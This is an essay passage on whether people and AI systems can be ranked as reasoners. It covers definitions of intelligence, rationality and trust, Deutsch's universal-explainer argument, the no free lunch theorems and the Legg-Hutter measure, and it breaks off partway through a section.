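# Whether human and artificial intelligence can be ranked, and which decision-makers to trust

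## What is being compared when one reasoner is called better than another?

A reasoner is any person, group, formula or AI system that turns information into judgments or choices. People often compare reasoners, as when a patient chooses between two doctors, a bank weighs its loan officers against a scoring formula, or a firm decides whether a junior lawyer or an AI system should review a contract. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much people differ in their ability to reason, and psychologists have tried for more than a hundred years to measure the differences.

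The word "better" can compare at least four things: ability (who can solve more problems, or harder ones), quality of reasoning (who forms beliefs and makes choices as one should), trustworthiness (whom it is wise to rely on) and authority (who has the right to decide). Ordinary speech doesn't separate these, usually without harm, since a good surgeon tends to be able, careful, safe to rely on and in charge of the operating theatre. But someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose a couple buying a house take advice from the sharpest property lawyer in town and then learn that the seller is paying her. Her ability hasn't changed, and her reasoning may have no flaw, but the couple have lost their grounds for relying on her. Even an honest lawyer of equal ability would have no right to sign the contract in their place.

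### Ability and intelligence

People are better or worse at particular things. A translator can be better than an accountant at Portuguese but worse at tax returns. Comparing them is harder when we mean a general ability that shows up across many tasks, usually called intelligence. Definitions of intelligence vary widely. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, while Howard Gardner defined it as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

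Legg and Hutter noticed that definitions of intelligence repeatedly describe it as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and have also put this definition into mathematical form. It suits comparisons between people and machines because it refers to results rather than brains, schooling or test papers. By this definition, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else has very little intelligence. Because the definition puts no condition on what the goals are, a swindler who gets what he wants wherever he goes has a good deal of intelligence.

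Nobody can show that this definition is the correct one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six rival definitions for comparing humans with AI and prefers one of his own, based on the ability to predict and to benefit from predictions. He judges definitions by the criteria of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague everyday notion is more or less satisfactory, never simply right or wrong. Carnap's criteria were closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen notes that defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres would be exact, but nobody uses the word that way. He also warns against terms such as "broad" and "complex", which each reader can interpret differently. The warning applies to "a wide range of environments" too, because somebody has to choose which environments count, and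 the choice can change who ranks higher.

### Reasoning as one should

Rationality is the conformity of beliefs and choices to a standard of good reasoning. In *What intelligence tests miss*, the psychologists Stanovich and West (2014) divide it into epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality, which is acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs. They argue that intelligence tests measure neither. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but that would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. When Shane Frederick published the problem in 2005, he reported that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard had got it wrong. These students could presumably all do the subtraction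 but did not stop to check their answer.

Stanovich and West report that performance on a range of tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlates with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35. Squaring these figures shows that between 4 and 12 per cent of the variation in performance is associated with variation in intelligence. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence from the standpoint of what one already believes, was almost unrelated to intelligence in their university samples. University students differ less in intelligence than the public does, which lowers correlations, but Stanovich and West say that even after a correction for this, the .20 to .35 figures leave room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rational thinking. Stanovich uses the term "dysrationalia" for adequate intelligence without rational thought, and introduced it to general readers in Scientific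 American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*.

These studies equate intelligence with test scores. If intelligence is instead the ability to achieve goals, then bad reasoning that keeps people from achieving their goals also makes them less intelligent, and the gap between intelligence and good reasoning should shrink, though it probably does not disappear. A gifted trader can make money in every market she enters while believing in astrology, and a less gifted person can hold few beliefs but have evidence for all of them.

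### Reliability and trust

Reliability is how often a procedure gives correct or good results on a stated class of cases. It doesn't require intelligence. For example, an alarm clock wakes people at six more reliably than an intelligent friend would.

The words "on a stated class of cases" do a lot of work in that definition, as a medical example from Stanovich and West makes plain. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection, and it also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Give it to 1,000 people chosen at random and it will be right about the one who is infected and wrong about some 50 of the 999 who are not. Over everyone tested, that is a success rate of about 95 per cent. Among the 51 people with a positive result it is about 2 per cent. Both figures describe the same test, and a patient holding a positive result who asks how reliable it is needs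 the smaller one. (The most common answer, Stanovich and West report, is 95 per cent.)

When a reasoner has interests of its own, a good record is only part of the case for trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives competence to do a thing and willingness to do it as two clear conditions for being trustworthy. Most philosophers hold that trust takes more than reliance, since people who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Trust is also nearly always trust to do a particular thing, so someone might trust a neighbour with the house keys but not with the wiring.

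The lawyer paid by the seller meets the condition of competence but gives cause to doubt that he meets the other condition. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the same point about arbitrators in *Leviathan* in 1651 (in the chapter titled "Of Other Laws of Nature" in the Standard Ebooks edition). He argued that an arbitrator who stands to gain more if one side wins has in effect taken a bribe, even if he could not avoid it, "and no man can be obliged to trust him". Hobbes made no exception for very clever arbitrators, and cleverness could well make things worse, because the couple buying the house are less likely to notice when a skilled lawyer misleads them.

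### Deference, delegation and authority

Deference and delegation are different ways to rely on another reasoner. Deference is adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, as when a patient believes that she has gallstones because her doctor says so. Delegation is letting another reasoner make the choice. Someone can defer without delegating, as when the patient accepts the diagnosis but refuses the operation, or delegate without deferring, as when a passenger lets the taxi driver choose the route despite being privately sure that the ring road is quicker.

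Authority is a right to decide for others, which is different from skill at deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A workplace manager has practical authority, so when she assigns a task, her instruction displaces the employee's view that another task would be more efficient, even if he is right. It may not displace his view that the task is dangerous, because her authority has limits.

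The philosopher Lea Brilmayer gives a contrasting case. The chairman of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. Nobody objects, so the members are bound to attend. If a window washer made the same proposal and nobody objected, the members would not have agreed to anything, even if the date were convenient.

### Ability and moral worth

None of these comparisons measures anyone's worth. A slow learner and a prize-winning physicist have the same right not to be robbed. Thomas Jefferson made the classic statement of this point in a letter of 25 February 1809 to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop. Grégoire had defended the intellectual capacities of Black people, which Jefferson had publicly doubted. Jefferson replied that whatever their degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of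 other people's persons or property.

Jefferson failed to live up to his own principle. He held people in slavery all his adult life, and in October of the same year, in a letter to Joel Barlow, he rejected Grégoire's view that race has no bearing on intelligence. His argument still holds despite his conduct and his errors about race, because it doesn't depend on who is intelligent. If equal standing depended on equal ability, every new test of ability could threaten it.

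### The claim that reason is equally shared

Some writers have nevertheless claimed that people are equal in reason itself. Three versions recur, and they are different kinds of claim.

Descartes begins *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason* (1637) by remarking that good sense is the most evenly distributed thing in the world, since even people who are hard to please in everything else do not wish for more of it than they have. He thinks they are unlikely to all be mistaken, so the power of judging well and telling truth from error must be "by nature equal in all men". Opinions differ, he says, because people direct their thoughts along different paths and attend to different things. He adds that a slow traveller who keeps to the straight road gets further than a runner who leaves it.

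This is weak evidence, because people would be just as content with their share if bad judges could not tell that they judged badly, and Stanovich and West count overconfidence among the common failures of rationality. Descartes also took an argument from the philosophers of his day, that reason is what makes us human and that members of a species differ only in incidental qualities, not in how much they have of what defines the species. Among the incidental qualities he listed quickness of thought, clarity of imagination and fullness of memory, and he often wished that he had as much of these as some other people. A modern psychologist would call much of that list intelligence. But in the second part of the *Discourse* he also wrote of sensible, modest people who recognise that others are better at distinguishing truth from error, which is the power he had called equal. The two passages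 are consistent only if everyone has the same basic capacity and some people use it better than others. So Descartes did mean to state a fact, though a limited one, and he used it to support a method, since if everyone has the capacity, what matters is how they use it.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, used the same argument from contentment much more ironically, noting that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most people. He also made a narrower factual claim, setting aside science, a skill "which very few have and but in few things", and claiming equality only for prudence, the practical judgment that comes from experience. He thought people gain equal prudence if they spend equal time on the same things and apply themselves equally. Since people do not apply themselves equally, their prudence can still differ considerably, but Hobbes needed only rough equality, in which no one is so superior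 that he can claim a benefit which others may not claim as well.

Two chapters later, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes stopped relying on natural equality as a fact. Aristotle had taught that wiser people are by nature fit to command. Hobbes answered that hardly anyone is so foolish as not to prefer governing himself, and that when people who consider themselves wise fight those who distrust their own wisdom, they seldom win. He argued that people should acknowledge equality if nature made them equal, and must admit it even if nature did not, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This equality is a political presumption, so proof of unequal intelligence would not refute it.

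In 1818 Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher, was lecturing at Louvain, in what is now Belgium, to students who knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. According to Zipory's *Intelligence*, he gave them a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and told them through an interpreter to work through it and then write in French what they thought of it. The essays were good, which surprised him. He concluded that people can learn without anyone explaining things to them, and he went on to teach subjects he did not know, such as the piano. In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), the philosopher Jacques Rancière retold the story and built a theory of equality on it. He argued that a teacher may direct a student's will by giving orders, such as "read this book", but that explaining mainly teaches the student that his own intelligence is inferior.

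In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster*, a chapter named after Rancière's book, Citton (2010) twice qualifies Jacotot's successes with "so we are told", and the caution is fair. Even if true, the story shows only that Jacotot's students could learn French without explanations, not that they learned it equally well or that each could have gone as far as any other. Rancière grants that performances differ. In a passage at the top of *The critique of the school in post 68 French thought* (2022), an interview on the website Autonomies, he attributes the differences to how much energy the will gives to the intelligence, and denies any underlying hierarchy of capacity. No test could refute that, because one can always blame a poor result on the will.

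The objection would not trouble Rancière. As Citton explains, he holds that nobody can observe or prove the equality of intelligence, and that the task is to see what people can do when we assume it. Jacotot used the assumption as a teaching method. Rancière also uses it politically, against experts who use their knowledge to silence everyone else. Neither use gives any reason to think that two reasoners will do equally well on a given problem.

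### AI systems in late 2026

Descartes, Hobbes and Jacotot were comparing people with people. Comparisons now include machines that are very different from chess computers or the chatbots of a few years ago. By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. Given a goal, they plan, use software tools and correct their own mistakes over long stretches. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, had already judged that artificial systems exceed people in essentially every measure of processing, such as speed and memory. They attributed the remaining limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and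 an apparent lack of awareness. More than a billion people use AI. The methods for giving these systems the aims their makers intend, and for monitoring them, are still imperfect.

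## Are all general reasoners equal in principle?

AI systems already process information faster than people and hold more of it in memory. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks this makes no fundamental difference. He argues that people can in principle understand anything that any being can understand, so an AI with the same general power would be our equal. A different argument for equality starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which the researchers David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. They proved that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average over all possible problems. The theorems apply to every method, while Deutsch's argument applies only to general reasoners, which can turn to any subject, as people can and a chess program can't.

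### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they could come to explain anything that has an explanation. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch took "fundamentally intelligent" to mean capable, in principle, of all the same types of cognition, including science, art and falling in love, and argued from the theory of computation.

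In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, given suitable instructions, can imitate all the others. Computer scientists call a device with this flexibility Turing-complete. An old laptop has it, apart from its limited memory, so it can run any program that a supercomputer can run if its owner keeps adding memory and is prepared to wait. Deutsch says that brains are Turing-complete too. His argument then runs as follows:

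1. A brain can run any program that any computer can run, within the limits of its speed and memory.
2. People can make up differences of speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.
3. Specialised hardware is no exception. If some part of the brain produces mathematical insight, or love, it does so by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the other parts. An artificial device could compute those signals and do the same job.
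4. So no being has hardware that gives it concepts which people could never have.
5. So people and AIs can reach the same explanations.

Some philosophers reject the starting point. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that machines can never match general human intelligence, and that we can't prove otherwise just by pointing out that brains are physical and that physical systems are computable. But nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer could not simulate in principle, so Deutsch's assumption is reasonable, though unproved. The step from 4 to 5 is harder to defend.

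### Running a program and understanding it

Suppose someone prints out the code of a strong chess program and gives it to a patient clerk who has never heard of chess. With enough paper and enough centuries, the clerk could work out by hand every move the program would make, and those moves would beat the world champion. He would have computed everything that the program computes, and he still couldn't explain why any of the moves was good. (The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980, about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, to argue that computers understand nothing. The clerk supports a weaker point, that carrying out a computation doesn't give a person the understanding, whatever one thinks about computers.)

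Deutsch therefore needs the extra premise that a person can come to understand, and not merely compute, whatever any other reasoner can understand. He told Patel that his case had a hardware half and a software half, and this premise belongs to the software half. The astronomer Martin Rees doubts the premise. He thinks extraterrestrials might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't. In the interview, Deutsch answered by repeating step 3, that any special hardware the extraterrestrials have only adds computing capacity.

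Deutsch's own remarks about apes show why this isn't enough. He guesses that an ape's brain, despite its smaller memory, could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. In that case apes lack the program, and two brains with adequate hardware can still differ enormously in what they can explain. Rees could restate his suggestion and say that some alien program may be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's. Even if we could load that program into a human brain, none of us would have understood the alien's physics. Deutsch describes the ape experiment as creating a person inside deficient hardware, and by the same reasoning the human brain would now house an alien.

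Deutsch replies in the book that there is no higher kind of program for Rees to appeal to. He argues that a mind either can create explanations or it can't, and that claiming some things must remain beyond human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural. So in the interview he denied that animals have even a little creativity. Patel described a cat that discovers it can open a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for coping with places it has never seen, as a wolf's genes do when it chases a rabbit through unfamiliar trees. He added that no animal can tell a story.

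Deutsch may be right about cats. His charge of supernaturalism is weaker, because quantum mechanics is beyond apes and isn't supernatural. Something could be beyond us in the same way without being beyond everyone. In Deutsch's favour, people have kept extending what they understand with writing, mathematics and computers, and nobody has produced a concept that people are inherently unable to grasp, though it is hard to see how anyone could show us one. So the premise may be true, but it is a claim about minds, and Turing's theorem doesn't establish it.

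### Time, memory and unequal learners

Even if Deutsch is right about understanding, the equality that follows leaves out a good deal, as his own example shows. A salesman wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 10,000 times the present age of the universe. Cleverer methods solve the problem in moments. Someone who knows only the slow method could eventually compute the same things as someone who knows a fast one, but only the second person would get the answer in a useful amount of time.

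Deutsch answers that we can acquire whatever makes another reasoner faster. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if it is possible, the difference remains until somebody does it, and AI systems may have improved again by then. Elliot Temple, a writer who draws on Deutsch's book, estimates that an AI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on a problem. He means this to be reassuring, but most people competing against 1,000 others would not call the two sides equal.

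The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects along these lines in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), where he quotes Deutsch's conclusion that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". He replies that even if people could eventually understand everything, they have plenty of shortcomings now, and nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out robots capable of exterminating us. A difference in military power would surely be important. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) added that by the same argument he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, because both of them are universal explainers.

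An anonymous commenter protested that Deutsch had never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity. This is fair, since the full passage in Deutsch's book allows for machines that think the way humans do, but faster and with more working memory. He denies that there could be a mind whose concepts we are unable to follow. A chess player can follow Carlsen's explanation of how he won and still lose the next game. But "in every important sense" is a much stronger claim, and Häggström's reply does refute it.

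People also differ greatly in what they learn, which is a difficulty for the theory that they are all universal explainers. Patel cited a national survey of adult literacy in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level and had trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could. Brain damage can limit what someone learns, but Deutsch thought a quarter of the population was far too many for hardware to be the cause, and that the difference must therefore lie in software, which includes the ideas and habits people acquire from their culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

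Patel then raised studies of identical twins adopted by different families. He put the correlation between the twins' IQ scores at 0.8, about what one would expect from the same person taking the test twice, and said that shared hardware explains this easily. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that parents might respond unconsciously to some trait that identical twins share, and that how they treat a child at around age four might determine its later IQ. Patel pointed out that families in different places would all have to react in the same way to a trait that no researcher has identified. Deutsch thought this possible, since parents unconsciously process a lot of information about their children.

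It is possible, but Deutsch offered no evidence for such a trait, and an unknown cause could explain away almost any result. His appeal to what people want has the same weakness as Rancière's appeal to the will. His distinction between hardware and software also matters less than it seems to. Even if learners differed only in their software, those differences could take years to change, and an employer hiring a bookkeeper this week would still have reason to prefer an applicant who can already do arithmetic.

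### No free lunch

Wolpert published the theorems about learning in 1996, and he and Macready published the version for search, such as looking for the shortest route, in 1997. The smallest case of learning needs only two berries. A forager picks them from the same bush, tastes the first and predicts the taste of the second. Each berry is either sweet or bitter, so there are four possible worlds:

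| First berry | Second berry | "Predict the same" | "Predict the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | sweet | right | wrong |
| sweet | bitter | wrong | right |
| bitter | sweet | wrong | right |
| bitter | bitter | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in two of the four worlds. Tasting the first berry doesn't help the forager choose between the rules, because if it is sweet, two worlds remain and each rule is right in one of them. Always predicting "sweet" is also right in two of the four worlds. If the four worlds are equally likely, all these rules are right half the time.

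Now suppose the berries on a bush usually match, so the two matching worlds each have 45 per cent of the weight and the other two each have 5 per cent. "Predict the same" is then right 90 per cent of the time, and "predict the opposite" is right 10 per cent of the time.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general rule behind this. In simplified form, the expected score of a method A is

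E(A) = Σ P(f) × S(A, f),

where f runs over all possible problems, P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, and S(A, f) is the method's score on it, counting only cases that it has not already seen. For "predict the same", the sum is 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.9. The theorems state that the plain total of the scores, Σ S(A, f), is the same for every method. If all problems are equally probable, every method must therefore have the same expected score. If they aren't, a method does well when it succeeds on the problems that are likely to arise.

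Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a slightly larger case, in which someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. A sensible method and a perverse one therefore differ only in which histories they predict well.

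The tie depends on the strange assumption that all worlds are equally likely. Suppose a forager has tasted 99 of the 100 berries on a bush, and all were sweet. Only two of the original worlds are still possible, one in which the last berry is sweet and one in which it is bitter. They started with equal weight, so they are still equally likely, and she has learned nothing about the last berry from the other 99. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who concluded that weighting all worlds equally defines a universe in which learning is impossible, so it isn't surprising that good and bad learners do equally well there.

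### The world we live in

Wolpert uses the theorems to show how much scientists take for granted. He never claimed that all methods work equally well in practice, and he writes that nobody should read the theorems as recommending equal weights. He imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite methods. The first uses cross-validation, which means she tests the methods on data she has held back and picks whichever does best. The second runs the same test and picks whichever does worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. We would still prefer the first scientist's approach, but Wolpert's point is that no one has managed to state the assumption about the world that justifies this preference.

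Wolpert adds that it isn't enough to say that the real world favours some problems over others, because it might favour the ones on which our methods fail. In the berry case, if 90 per cent of the weight lay on the worlds where the berries differ, "predict the opposite" would be the better rule. He also proves that if one averages over all possible ways of weighting the problems, the methods again do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the difficulty up a level, since treating all weightings alike also has to be justified. They think the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that all methods are equivalent.

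They argue that only a weaker claim holds. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. This rules out a perfect learner, but it doesn't make all learners equal. They cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on certain prediction problems in which, for every method, another does well in all the same situations and in some further ones. In these problems, some methods are therefore strictly better than others, but none is best.

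There is also evidence about which problems the world contains. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measured how far real data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so patterned strings have lower complexity than random ones. Almost all possible strings are close to random. At most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, and 21 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. The paper found that real data sets, by contrast, could be compressed a great deal.

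Goldblum and colleagues then trained neural networks designed for recognising images on tables of data about such things as airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks could still learn from the tables, although the data had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. The language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings showed the same bias. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems in very different fields share a kind of simplicity, so one learner that favours simple answers can do well in many of them.

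Wolpert would say that this is consistent with his theorems, and he'd be right, because a preference for simple answers is itself an assumption about the world. But the question is whether reasoners are equal in this world, where bread has nourished people for thousands of years and berries from the same bush tend to taste alike. Here a person who learns from experience does better than one who bets against it, and does so in cooking, medicine and navigation alike. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from the theorems that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. That may be so, but specifying one brings back the differences between learners. (How to weight the environments is a problem for any formal measure of intelligence.)

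### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers used versions of both arguments against each other. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because we don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no free lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he counted both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing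 machines. He also found it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess.

Hassabis's claim is close to the first step of Deutsch's argument, and the words "given enough time, memory and data" limit it in the same way. Neither man was arguing that people and machines are equal. Two students who could both eventually learn calculus are not equal if one needs a month and the other 300 years.

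Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. We feel general, they say, because we can't perceive our blind spots. They note that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can now play far better.

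The remark about Carlsen is a useful corrective to treating human performance as the top of the scale. The argument from the number of possible problems is less convincing. Nearly all of those problems have no pattern to learn, like predicting the taste of each berry on a bush where taste is random. No reasoner of any kind could learn to solve them, so failing at them is hardly a blind spot.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorems to argue that specialists will outperform generalists, so the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. The theorems alone favour neither, so the argument also needs the claim that tasks compete for a system's limited resources. Sometimes they do, and AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein shapes, is a good example of what specialisation can achieve. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning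 several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and Goldblum and colleagues found that real tasks often do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They leave open who decides which tasks are useful. The proposal assumes that reasoners can be unequal, since a system that learns every useful task faster than we do would be better than us in a sense that matters, even if it failed at most of the problems mathematicians can define.

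LeCun still thinks people learn faster than AI. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself anywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of training data. One reader objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Another pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first lesson, and the comparison depends heavily on whether those years count.

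## Can people and AI systems be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

The 17-year-old in LeCun's example can drive after 20 hours of lessons, and an AI system can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Anyone who wants to call one of them more intelligent has to decide how much weight to give each ability. People who talk about AI passing "human level" often assume that this can be done, and that every person and machine has a place on a single scale.

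IQ scores don't provide a single scale for people and AI systems. Psychologists calculate IQ by comparing a person's performance with that of a large group of people, whose average score they set at 100. Such comparisons make little sense for machines, which can differ from one another by orders of magnitude and improve every year. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore looked for an absolute measure that would give an agent the same score regardless of who else took the test.

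### A sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To express this mathematically, they treat every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the money. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

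An agent's score is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule that fixes what it does next, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
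- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

Legg and Hutter's measure is the same kind of weighted sum as Wolpert's, except that Wolpert did not specify the weights. Because Legg and Hutter's weights are unequal, the no free lunch theorems don't apply.

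There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the pattern behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter's weights reward agents that share this preference. (Simple doesn't mean easy. An elaborate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex, and nobody could fail in it.)

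An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, an imaginary agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It considers all possible environments, starts with the formula's weights for them, revises those weights with experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

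Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, though one could estimate it by testing the agent in a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score. They note that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

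### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list may take one word in one language and half a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine to run the programs, and a different machine gives different weights.

Mathematicians have proved that switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translation program of fixed length can convert one machine's programs for the other. A few extra bits hardly matter when compressing long files, but in Legg and Hutter's formula every bit halves or doubles a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could reorder the agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as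 the machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. For any policy that a computer could follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For any version of AIXI, some other reference machine gives it a score close to 0 while different agents score close to 1.

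The result about AIXI is the easier one to prove. Given AIXI's first action, we can define an environment in which that action leads to no reward ever again and any other first action leads to the full reward. We can then choose a reference machine on which this environment has so short a program that it gets nearly all the weight in the test. AIXI therefore loses almost all of the possible score with its first action.

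The result about arbitrary policies depends on what Leike and Hutter call a "dogmatic prior". (A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possible environments before it has any experience.) Think of a man whose village has taught him that anyone who leaves the valley will suffer for ever. He stays, so he never finds out whether it's true. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that works in the same way:

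1. Choose a policy, however silly.
2. Define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.
3. Give this environment, say, 99 per cent of the weight, and share out the remaining 1 per cent among all environments in the usual way.
4. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the normal ones produce the same observations, so experience never reduces the 99 per cent.
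5. Departing from the policy can therefore bring at most about 1 per cent of the possible reward, even if everything goes perfectly in the normal environments. An agent that expects more than this from obeying will obey.

A worse policy needs a larger threat, such as 99.99 per cent, but some figure is always large enough. The best possible agent under these weights follows the policy, so the policy scores close to the maximum.

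These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by asking how easily machines can simulate each other, but the calculation has no solution. One could require a machine that is easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

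Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, Hutter's own invention, is "entirely subjective". That may go a little too far. The proofs show that absurd weights produce absurd rankings, but they don't show whether the weights that sensible people might choose would produce very different rankings of any particular person and machine. Still, the formula doesn't determine the weights, so anyone who uses it to rank people and AI systems has to defend a choice.

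### Rankings that survive a change of weights

Some comparisons don't depend on that choice. Suppose a firm tests three candidates, P, Q and R, on drafting contracts and checking accounts. Each could be a person or an AI system.

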